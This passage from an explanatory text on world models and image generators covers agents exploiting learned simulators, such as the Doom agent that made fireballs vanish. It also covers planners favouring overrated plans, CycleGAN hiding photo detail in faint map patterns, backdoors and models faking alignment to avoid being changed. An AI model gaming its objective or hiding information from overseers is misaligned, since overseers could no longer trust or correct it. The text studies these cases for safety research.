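If the problem is ambiguous data, the most direct remedy is to add examples in which the features conflict, and a few may be enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. Kang and colleagues improved their model's handling of medium speeds by putting back part of the missing range, without increasing the total number of clips. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to find such examples automatically, by training agents on the environments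 where they fall furthest short of the best possible score. In simple grid worlds, this made them more robust than training on random environments. The new examples must also vary. If a developer adds only small blue balls to the training set, the model may learn that small blue things are balls and still turn a large blue ball into a square.

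## Using a world model to plan, train or test an agent

An agent can use a model that generates robot videos to try thousands of actions and keep the one with the best predicted result. If the model overrates even a few actions, this search will tend to find them, whereas a person watching a generated video sees only what the model happens to produce.

To see why, let $J(a)$ be the true value of a plan $a$ and $e(a)$ the model's error, so that the predicted value is

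$$\hat J(a) = J(a) + e(a)$$

Suppose an agent compares 300 plans that are equally good in reality, and the model's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest predicted value will typically be overrated by nearly three points, since it ranks first because it has the largest positive error.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, distinguishes three ways of using a world model. An agent can plan with the model by comparing possible actions before each decision. It can also train on experience the model generates, and may never use the model again after training. Or developers can test a finished policy (the rule by which an agent chooses actions) in the model instead of in the real world.

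### How an error passes through the loop

Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. Here is a fuller version, step by step.

1. Observe: the robot's camera saw a box a moment ago, but a door now hides it. The model keeps only a short history, so its internal state no longer includes the box.
2. Imagine: the model predicts the view along several routes, and the route through the doorway looks clear.
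3. Evaluate: the planner scores the imagined routes and picks the doorway because it is the shortest way.
4. Act: the robot sets off. When the box comes into view, the brakes respond late.
5. Update: the robot records what happened, and developers later train the model on the recording.

The first error was a lapse of memory. Errors build up from frame to frame in an imagined run, or rollout, so each later step can make it worse. If each step has a 2% chance of a serious mistake, a rollout of 50 steps has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Evaluation then favors plans that look good because of such mistakes. Acting on one of these plans can take the robot into situations unlike the model's training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

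Updating the model can make the error permanent. Suppose the robot plans to drive forward, but an emergency system overrides it and brakes just before the box. If the recording pairs the outcome with the planned action instead of the executed one, the model will learn that driving at a box ends with the robot safely at rest.

To find out which step caused a crash, developers need a record of the predictions, the rejected plans and the executed actions as well as the outcome. For example, the model might have predicted the collision correctly while the planner's score ignored collisions.

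### The agent that put out fireballs

The first clear case of an agent exploiting a learned world is in David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models* (the skeptical survey mentioned earlier has the same title). They used a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the level.

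Ha and Schmidhuber first had a program play 10,000 rounds of a game with random moves. From the recordings, a network learned to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a very small agent, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the network's simulation of the game.

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rounds, and it could make a fireball disappear by moving a certain way as the fireball began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could also read the network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the game engine's memory, so it had many opportunities to manipulate the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case in the section "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

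To fix this, they made the learned game more random. The network predicts a probability distribution for the next frame, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it samples from that distribution. At 1.0 the network uses the probabilities it learned, and at lower temperatures it sticks more closely to the most likely outcome. The table gives average scores, with the spread between rounds after the ± sign.

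| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fire, whatever the agent does, because firing is never the most likely next event. Their fire is the only danger in the game, so the agent gets a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge. In the real game, it does no better than random moves. A low temperature resembles strong guidance in an image generator, since both remove less common outcomes.

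Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back, so the agent has to learn to dodge. It also makes exploits less reliable, because a trick that depends on the model responding in one particular way often fails when the responses vary, while dodging still works. Too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from, which probably explains the lower score in the real game at a temperature of 1.30.

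A developer who chose the temperature by the score in the learned game would have picked 0.10, the setting that did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only by testing the agents there.

A little surprisingly, 1.15 worked better than 1.0, the setting at which the model samples from the distribution it learned. The learned distribution may have been too narrow, in which case the extra randomness made the model more accurate. Or the agent may benefit from practicing in a harder game even if the game is less realistic. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, the best model for training an agent isn't always the best-calibrated one.

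### Larger models, same problem

Developers now train agents in much richer learned worlds. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, which trains a Minecraft-playing agent inside a video model trained mostly on recorded play. According to *世界模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the carmaker XPeng uses its world model X-World to test self-driving software and train it by reinforcement learning.

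As an agent improves, it reaches situations that the world model's training data didn't cover. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies, therefore keeps refining the world model as the policy changes. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a second network to estimate how reliable each imagined run is, and gives unreliable runs less weight. It reports better results on simulated robot tasks, but it relies on hand-picked signs of unreliability, so it may miss other kinds of error.

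Planners have the same problem, and more computation can make it worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied models that predict compressed features of future frames. A common planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted result is closest to the goal, samples 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. On a task of moving through a door in a wall, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted that the plans were getting closer and closer to the goal.

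The planner's final plans failed on 64 of the 122 problems that it had solved at some point in the 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier, and the other six failed at most 8%.

On the wall task, the predicted cost distinguished a plan that worked from one that had stopped working only 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success on that task to 52% but lowered it on two others. The model may mispredict the result of a sequence of actions even when each action is within that range.

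Tian and colleagues' remedy checks whether a plan's actions match the states the model predicts will follow. A small network estimates the movement between two successive predicted states. If the plan has the agent move five units to the right but the predicted states look like a move of two, the plan gets a penalty. This raised success on the wall task to 76% and added at most about 3% to planning time. Many of the model's errors on this task came from position labels that didn't match the frames, and retraining on corrected labels gave 82%. These tests took place in simulators, where a bad plan does no harm.

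### Accuracy about every action

A world model that an agent relies on is meant to predict accurately what follows from each action the agent might consider, including rare actions and bad ones. The training loss averages errors over the data, but the agent's results depend on the errors in the situations it reaches and the actions it evaluates. Those errors can be large even when the average over the data is tiny. For example, a robot that puts glasses on a shelf might be able to use either of two grips.

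| Grip | True failure rate | Imagined failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 1% |
| Careful | 4% | 4% |

A planner that maximizes the imagined chance of success will choose the fast grip, because its imagined success rate is 99%, compared with 96% for the careful grip. Over 1,000 glasses, the fast grip should break 10 according to the world model, but it actually breaks 100. The careful grip would have broken about 40. Sampling more imagined futures doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without correcting the world model's error.

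A test of average accuracy would barely reveal the problem. If the fast grip is one of 100 possible actions and the model is exactly right about the other 99, the average error in the failure rate is 0.09 percentage points, but the planner still picks the fast grip every time.

The model could have learned the 1% accurately from its training data. Suppose a team records 1,000 attempts with the fast grip, of which 100 fail, and throws out 91 of the failures because they make poor demonstrations. The remaining data contain 9 failures in 909 attempts, or about 1%. If the team also throws out failures from the robot's later work, retraining will not correct the estimate.

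### Testing robot policies in generated video

Testing a robot policy takes many trials on real hardware, and some of the most important trials would be dangerous. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 to respond to robot movements (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). The policy chooses its movements based on generated views from four cameras, Veo generates what the cameras would see next, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

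The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in Veo and on real two-armed robots. Veo ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. They also tested how well the best version performed under four kinds of change, such as a new background or an unfamiliar object. Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this is fairly weak evidence because it covers so few conditions.

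They measured ranking errors with a score called MMRV. For each condition, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that condition and any other that the model ranks on the wrong side of it. MMRV is the average of these differences. It was 0.06 for the four kinds of change, so the difference in the worst ranking mistake for each condition averaged about six percentage points.

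Good ranking is enough for choosing between two policies, but not for deciding whether either is safe to use. A model that predicted exactly half of every real success rate would have a perfect correlation and a perfect MMRV, but it would predict a 45% success rate for a robot that really succeeds 90% of the time.

Veo's errors made policies look worse than they were, possibly because it simulates contact between grippers and small objects poorly and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. Such errors could show a policy failing at a task it would complete in reality. Other models tend to make policies look better than they are. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that comparison models often overestimated success, and *ProWorld* (2026) warns that invented successes can hide a policy's real failures.

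*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the overestimate by comparing world models with a conventional simulator on three two-armed tasks. The best-fit line for the baseline model's predictions is $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate and $y$ is the predicted one. The overestimate is therefore largest for the worst policies. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would have a predicted success rate of about 18%, compared with about 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Training on alternative actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost removed the bias towards predicting success.

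To test for danger, Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into scenes and looked for unsafe robot behavior in the generated videos. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, the robot did so with scissors still lying on it. Both behaviors also occurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. *StressDream* (2026) deliberately steers a video model towards bad outcomes. This helps find problems that people can then check, but the share of imagined runs that fail is no longer an estimate of the real failure rate.

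### Failures missing from the training data

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the lean towards success "optimism bias" and define it as the probability that a model shows an action succeeding when it would fail in reality. They found it across the 12 model configurations they tested, and larger models weren't reliably better at following actions. They attribute the bias to robot datasets, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model can learn to predict from the opening frame that a hand near a cup will usually end up holding it, and make little use of the hand's actual movements. This resembles the misgeneralization described earlier, with the scene as the rival feature and the action as the intended one.

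Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof that the data may permit this. Suppose each situation $x$ in the data comes with only one action, $\pi(x)$. Take any predictor $f(x,a)$ that uses the action and define another that ignores it:

$$h(x) = f(x,\pi(x))$$

The two agree on every example in the data, so they have the same training loss. To rule out $h$, the data must include different actions in the same situation. Failures recorded in other situations don't necessarily provide this.

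Xu and colleagues therefore took successful demonstrations and changed the actions partway through, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran the altered versions to see which failed, then trained existing models on the results. In one group of simulated tasks, the original model had rated 79% of failing action sequences as likely successes. After the extra training this fell to 30%, or 38% on average across four training runs. The model learned much more about the difference between success and failure from 140 of these failures than from 140 ordinary failures by a robot policy.

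A less optimistic model isn't always more accurate, since a model that always predicts failure has no optimism bias. An evaluator therefore needs to report both how often the model rates failures as successes and how often it rates successes as failures. On another group of tasks, the original model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.7% of successes as failures, and the extra training hardly changed this. Even where the training worked, the share of successes that the model rated as failures rose from about 31% to 38%.

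Xu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm picking up a cup. An automatic measure classed 27 of 30 imagined failures as successes with ordinary training and 10 of 30 with theirs. The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because with ordinary training it classed 13 of 15 failures as successes, while human raters saw success in only 8 of the videos. Better predictions didn't make the robots better at their tasks. In one simulated kitchen experiment, success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 30 to 17 out of 30 after brief training on altered grasps, though it mostly recovered with longer training.

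*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for policy testing. Its world model, which also learns how attempts fail, predicted the real success rates of six robot policies with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The comparison covered 540 runs but only six policies, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle a very different policy.

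### What the evidence leaves open

Wang and colleagues sort evidence about world models into four levels: the model's predictions, the plans an agent makes from them, the resulting behavior, and the system's operation over time, including monitoring and updates. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. They cite research in which a model's accuracy at predicting one step ahead didn't necessarily correlate with how well an agent using it performed.

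Few of the reviewed studies trace an error from a prediction to a harmful outcome. Model studies often report accuracy without showing which predictions changed a plan, while studies of real robots often record a failure without the predictions that led to it. A planner could use uncertainty estimates to avoid actions whose outcomes are hard to predict, but some models assign high confidence to wrong predictions in situations where they have little data. A model can also be calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the plans that an agent selects. Few of the reviewed studies measure both the model's confidence about dangerous actions and the risk of the chosen plans.

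Updates are even less well tested. Retraining can improve a model on recent situations while making it worse on old ones, but most studies examine a single version. None of the evaluation resources in the review combines tests of the model's internal state, its ranking of alternative actions, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from a bad update. The review doesn't claim to cover every relevant paper, so some of these gaps may be smaller than they appear. Tian and colleagues later partly filled one gap by running the plans that the planner selected instead of measuring average prediction error.

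The field also lacks agreement on how to measure progress. Science and Technology Daily reports that a survey of 102 public benchmarks for world models, robots, self-driving and drones found them fragmented. The survey also noted that some benchmark builders compete on their own tests.

Wang and colleagues propose a more direct test for planning, which they present as a recommendation and not an established standard. Give the world model and an independent simulator the same starting point and the same list of candidate plans. If $\hat\tau$ is the plan that the world model ranks first, $\tau^*$ is the best plan according to the simulator, and $U$ is the simulator's score, the cost of trusting the model is

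$$U(\tau^*) - U(\hat\tau)$$

For the robot with the glasses, this is $0.96 - 0.90 = 0.06$, or six extra broken glasses per hundred. The test would reveal the error that average accuracy hid, as long as the list includes the careful grip and the simulator doesn't have the same error as the model about the fast grip.

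## Deciding whether refusal, goals and deception apply

Much of the research on chat assistants is about whether they refuse harmful requests, pursue hidden goals or deceive people. A plain image generator can't refuse a request, and it isn't obvious that it could have a goal or deceive anyone.

### Substitutes for refusal

A developer could train an image generator to return a gray square for certain prompts, but the gray square would just be another sample. Companies therefore limit harmful pictures by changing what the model tends to generate, or by checking its inputs and outputs.

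Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the training data. Stable Diffusion's developers removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0, but not for version 1.4. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) found that version 1.4 drew nudity in over 75% of images for the prompt "japanese body", compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. Version 2.0 showed less of this bias, but version 1.4 showed even less when they steered it with their own method. One likely reason filtering left some bias is the amount of data. The collection behind version 1.4 has over 2.32 billion captioned images, so if 3% were explicit and a filter caught 95% of those, about 3.5 million would remain. Filtering also removes images that some people need, such as accurate anatomy for medical teaching. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all objectionable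 material, because a model that has never learned what violence looks like is harder to steer away from it.

Their method, which is now mainly of historical interest, steers the model during sampling. It adds one term to ordinary guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big]$$

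Here $s$ is the guidance strength and $c_S$ is text listing unwanted content, such as violence and nudity. The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each element of the image, and is zero wherever the prompt isn't pulling the image towards the unwanted content. Most settings start this guidance after the first few denoising steps to preserve the overall composition.

The researchers collected 4,703 prompts written by real users and generated ten images for each. They calculated FID, which measures distance from real images, using a separate set of ordinary captions.

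| Strength of steering | Inappropriate images | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The classifiers that counted inappropriate images had a false alarm rate of roughly 9%, so many of the images they still flagged at the maximum setting were probably harmless. FID got worse, but people judged the steered image at least as good as the original about 64% of the time. The method needs three network passes per step instead of two. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the method out.

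Other methods remove a concept from the weights. A common approach trains the model so that its noise estimate for, say, "blood" matches what a frozen copy would produce when guided away from blood. The steering is then part of the model and adds no computation at sampling time. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, warn that such edits often reduce image quality, especially when developers remove many concepts. Removed concepts can also often be recovered, because the edit may only break the link between certain words and certain pictures, leaving much of what the model learned about the pictures in the weights. Liu and colleagues noted in their survey that even further training on harmless data can bring unsafe concepts back.

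Developers can also use DPO to tune a model on pairs of images in which the safe image is marked as preferred. This makes unsafe images less likely but doesn't reduce their probability to zero. If a model draws gore in 10% of its images for some prompt, and tuning lowers the reward for gore by $5\beta$, the share in the ideal tuned model falls to about 0.07%, or around 750 images per million.

Lei and colleagues let the preferred image depend on the user. They built 44,100 preference pairs for 1,000 simulated people, and a parent and an artist who works with violent themes can prefer opposite images in the same pair. A small add-on network takes the user's profile as input and makes image generation about 6% slower. The larger drawback is that the profiles include age, religion and mental health, which many users wouldn't want to share with an image service.

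Classifiers around the model come closest to refusal. One can check the prompt and another can check the finished image, and the product can return an error message if either check fails. Prompt checks alone miss a lot. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts collected by Schramowski and colleagues as toxic, but 39% of the resulting images were inappropriate. Image checks also disagree with each other. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 prompt-image pairs that people had submitted as unsafe. The safety classifier LlavaGuard flagged 34% of them, and ShieldGemma flagged 25%.

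The main drawback of a classifier is false alarms. If 1% of images are harmful, and a classifier blocks 90% of those and 2% of the rest, it will block 90 harmful images and 198 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so more than two-thirds of the blocked images would be harmless.

### Disagreement about harm

Each of these methods needs somebody to decide which images are harmful. Rastogi and colleagues studied how much people disagree about this in their dataset, DIVE. They recruited 637 raters from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. About 20 to 30 people rated each pair of prompt and image for harm to themselves and to others, on a five-point scale.

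Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs on which earlier raters were split, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

The differences between groups were real but modest. When asked about harm to themselves, women gave a higher score than men 55% of the time, and Black raters gave a higher score than White raters 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The highest figure for any comparison between age groups was 50.3%. When raters were asked about harm to others, the figures for gender and ethnicity fell to 52% and 53%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, and a developer couldn't predict much about what a person finds harmful from that person's group.

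Even so, the choice of raters can change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five people from one group and compared them with panels of five from everyone else. Of the 450 pairs related to bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panels judged safe. The automatic classifiers, and separate raters trained in safety policy, also missed many of the bias problems that the diverse raters found. They did better on sexual images, as one would expect, since people can recognize nudity without the background knowledge needed to recognize a stereotype.

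Personalized safety settings are one answer to such disagreement, but a person's limits are hard to infer from a profile. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small vision-language model to imitate raters from each group, and its scores correlated only weakly with the real ones (about 0.23). Lei and colleagues used a different model to infer their simulated users' preferences, and report high agreement in a human check ($\kappa = 0.83$). That check suggests the labels are good, but the simulated users can't confirm that the labels describe what they want.

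Personalization also can't settle questions about harm to third parties. A user may be comfortable with a sexualized picture of a classmate, but the classmate's objection should count for more. Lei and colleagues exclude some categories, including illegal content, from personalization for a similar reason.

### Harm in the output and harm in the action

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the right tool when the harm is in the output. If a text contains instructions for wrongdoing, withholding the text prevents the harm. An agent that deletes a user's records is different, because the command itself is ordinary text. The harm depends on whether the agent had permission, which the model may have no way to know. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority that the user granted, the action is safe in this respect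 only when

$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

Li and Zhao cite a language model trained to reject malicious instructions, which it did over 90% of the time on a standard test. When researchers gave it a tool for deleting accounts, it carried out malicious deletions in 78% of attacks, while the version without this training refused. Li and Zhao conclude that a separate program should check each action against the permissions.

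Their distinction suggests that blocking pictures is sensible for gore or sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. It works less well for many other pictures. The generated picture of a flooded street, for instance, becomes harmful only if someone passes it off as news. Whether an edited photo of a real person is abusive can depend on consent, which isn't visible in the image. Blocking individual pictures also can't correct a biased mix of nurses across a model's outputs.

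Refusal could be dangerous in a world model that a robot uses to plan. If the robot is about to drive into someone, the planner needs the model to predict the injury. If a developer filtered violent footage out of the training data, the model might rarely predict that people get hurt, which would make reckless plans look safe. The safety check belongs on the robot's actions, and the model should still predict disasters accurately.

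### Predictors and simulators

Since 2022, some alignment researchers have described models that learn by prediction as simulators. On this view, a language model is something like the laws of physics, which apply equally to a chess player and a falling rock and do not have the player's goal of winning. A language model can similarly write a villain's dialogue without having the villain's aims. Any goals belong to the simulated character, who exists only until the text ends.

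Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, develop a related view and explicitly include models that output images and video. They treat a model as predicting what a "camera" will show, where a camera is any process that turns the world into data. For an image generator, this process includes taking pictures, captioning them, uploading them and selecting them for training. A prompt then specifies what the camera shows without guaranteeing what is true. If $s$ is a possible state of the world, the prediction is

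$$p(x|c) = \sum_s p(s|c)\,p(x|s,c)$$

Their example is a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A model could correctly predict that the camera will show the diamond even though a thief has stolen it and put up a screen with its picture. This matters for planning. Even if the world model never makes a mistake, a robot that chooses whichever action leads to the best-looking predicted video could choose a bad one, such as pushing broken glasses out of the camera's view.

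World models fit the simulator description fairly well, since they start from a situation and generate what happens next, one frame at a time. But a video model that generates all its frames together doesn't step forward through time, and the denoising steps of an image model don't correspond to events in the scene. A more general objection is that good prediction doesn't require simulating the process behind the data. For example, the model in Kang and colleagues' experiment relied on a shortcut when it turned balls into squares because of their color. "Predictor" is a safer word than "simulator" because it describes only what the training rewards.

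Preference tuning perhaps complicates matters less than one might expect. Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a way of conditioning a predictor. The reweighting that defines the ideal tuned model has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. If tuning multiplies the odds of one kind of picture over another by seven, the tuned model matches an untuned predictor that has learned the picture came from a collection that accepts the first kind seven times as readily. Without the penalty, the comparison fails, because the model can end up producing a single picture that no longer resembles a prediction of anything.

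### What a hidden goal would be

Suppose a video model had the hidden goal of making people favor one brand of car. If it only drew that brand's cars a little shinier, a bias in the training data would be enough to explain it. Reaching the same end by different means would be evidence of a goal, for example if the model showed rival cars breaking down once shiny paint no longer impressed viewers. A plain generator gets no information about how viewers react, so it would have to infer from the prompt alone which approach would work.

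An image model also has no memory between samples. Each picture starts from fresh noise, and only the weights, which are the same for every user, carry over from the last one. A tendency could persist in the weights, but a plan that spanned several pictures would be very hard to carry out. A world model could carry out a plan across frames more easily because its frames feed back into its input, but only for as long as its history lasts. Generated pictures could also carry a plan forward by ending up in the training data of later models, but this would be slow and unreliable.

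Ordinary diffusion training doesn't reward planning within a picture either, such as adjusting the estimate at one step to make a later step easier. The network learns from real images with noise added, so its estimate at one step never affects the next training example.

Reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO treat denoising as a series of decisions with a reward at the end, so training reinforces early steps for what they lead to later. One could argue that this turns a predictor into something that seeks reward. The model that Black and colleagues tuned did raise its reward by writing the number "six" above eight turtles, which led the scorer to misjudge the image.

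The standard reply would be that the episode ends when the picture is finished. Nothing that happens afterwards can change the reward, so training favors steps that affect the current picture and doesn't directly reward influencing the next user. This reply is strong for a model tuned on scores for single images. It is weaker for a world model trained on long rollouts, and weaker still if a company rewards pictures for bringing users back the following week, because the reward would then depend on how the picture changes people. Even then, selecting for an effect in training wouldn't prove that the model represents that effect as a goal.

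Hubinger and colleagues also consider the more worrying possibility that a model has some other goal and performs well in training only to avoid being changed. They think this is less likely when the intended goal is simple, because pretending to have that goal then gives a model less of an advantage in training. "Predict the data" is much simpler to specify than "satisfy human preferences", even for a system that understands the world. They acknowledge that the model must also learn which camera it is predicting, and that different answers can fit the same data.

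The argument applies to very capable predictors. It excludes models that are loose collections of rules of thumb, on the expectation that they couldn't perform at a human level, but many image generators may fit that description fairly well. Preference tuning also brings back the complicated goal that prediction avoided. So the argument gives some reason to worry less about pretrained video models, but a weaker reason to worry less about tuned ones.

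### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can cause harm without any hidden goal if people act on its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts that a stock's price will fall. Investors see the prediction and sell, which makes the price fall.

To see why accuracy doesn't prevent this, imagine a forecast of whether a bank will collapse tomorrow. If the forecast is 10%, most customers stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If the forecast is 99%, everyone withdraws their money and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Under the log score used earlier for the falling ball, the first has an expected score of

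$$0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.9\ln 0.9 = -0.325$$

and the second has an expected score of −0.056, which is better. A model that chose its forecast for the best score would therefore choose the one that destroys the bank, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict.

Current video and world models mostly have no such incentive, because their predictions never influenced the recordings they learn from. Hubinger and colleagues point out that these recordings also contain nothing to discourage the behavior, so it isn't clear how a much more capable model would generalize.

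The harm can also occur without any incentive. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) covers the medical version. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors stop offering them a treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly, which makes the model look accurate. Robots have a similar problem. If a world model wrongly predicts that a careful grip will drop the glasses, the planner never uses that grip, so no new recording corrects the mistake.

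One remedy is to ignore some predictions at random and score the model only on those cases. For instance, if the worst outcome is a dropped glass, a planner could use the grip it ranks second in one run out of 20. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a version of this for powerful predictors but are fairly pessimistic about it, because other AI systems might still infer what the model would have predicted and react to that.

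### Hidden detail in generated maps

The best-known case of an image model hiding information comes from *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The researchers trained a system to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, using about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps.

CycleGAN has two generators. One, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and the other, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generators to make realistic pictures. To ensure that the map shows the same place as the photograph, training also includes a check that each picture survives a round trip:

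$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

The system passed this check suspiciously well. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In the generated map the same area was plain gray, yet the dots reappeared in the right places when $G$ turned the map back into a photograph. When the researchers increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint pattern in areas that had looked empty.

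They then added noise to the maps. A change of about three brightness levels out of 256, too small for a person to notice, disrupted the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in the fine pattern rather than the visible map.

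The hidden pattern results from the training loss. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't show the color of a roof or the position of every tree. An ordinary map therefore can't contain enough information to restore the photograph, but the round-trip loss penalizes any missing detail. The discriminator would have flagged visible dots on the map, but a faint pattern could store the detail without being detected. Chu and colleagues also found that $G$ became more sensitive to tiny changes during training, so the two generators were in effect developing a shared code.

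Chu and Zhmoginov presented the work at a workshop called "Machine Deception", and CycleGAN's behavior does count as concealment in effect. Someone who looked at the map and the restored photograph would have wrongly concluded that the system had learned to work out the photograph from the streets. But the experiment isn't evidence of intent. Gradient descent adjusted the weights to reduce the loss, and a faint pattern was an easier way to do that than a visible one. Nothing suggests that the network represented an observer or the observer's beliefs. A pattern that appeared only when nobody was going to check for it, for example, would be evidence of intent, but CycleGAN hid information in nearly every photograph's map.

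*AI Finds A Way* lists the case as an example of a system satisfying an objective in an unintended way, and notes that this can happen without reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel to store the missing details, so that the system does not have to hide them. They also warn about any training setup in which one network reads another's output. A planner trained together with a world model could develop a similar code, and would then use information that people watching the video could not see. A simple test for this is to add a little noise to the frames and check whether the plans change.

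A person can also hide behavior in a model deliberately, by tampering with its training to plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews a number of such attacks. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because even 10,000 test prompts will miss it if none of them contains the trigger. It makes sense to call this deception by the attacker rather than by the model.

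### Shutdown and oversight

Researchers worry that a capable agent might resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. A plain generator has no process running between requests, and ordinary training gives it no reward for staying in use. Stopping it halfway through a picture leaves a noisy image. If a robot plans with a world model, this concern applies to the whole robot, and operators need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

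Oversight of a generator mostly means keeping records of the model version, the settings and the outputs, and being able to withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. If the model is open, the company can stop distributing the weights but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Whether vision models matter for alignment

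*image generation and alignment*, a discussion from January 2023, offers several possible reasons why alignment researchers paid so little attention to image models. Language models may have attracted researchers first and kept them, or may be easier to study. Image models may also carry less risk, and any risk they do carry may come from the part that processes language. One participant adds that many animals have had better vision than ours for hundreds of millions of years, yet this has not threatened the advantage that language gives us. The same participant accepts that racial bias is a real concern, but separates it from the concern about AI taking over.

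This argument is persuasive for a plain image generator, which has no memory, takes no actions and learns nothing from the people who use it. The comparison with animals is less convincing for world models, because a hawk's eyesight serves only the hawk, while developers can connect one video model to thousands of robots and use it to choose the robots' actions. Language and vision are also less separate now that Genie 4 works with a language model that plans what happens in the scene.

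Vision models are useful for research even if they aren't very dangerous themselves. Anyone can see that a blue ball has turned into a square, but showing that a chat assistant has learned the wrong rule can take a long argument. In 2017, Chu and colleagues found two networks using a hidden code, well before such codes became a common worry about language models.

### Looking inside a diffusion model

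Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. In many image generators, the easiest part to inspect is cross-attention, the mechanism by which words influence the picture. Zhang and colleagues give the formula:

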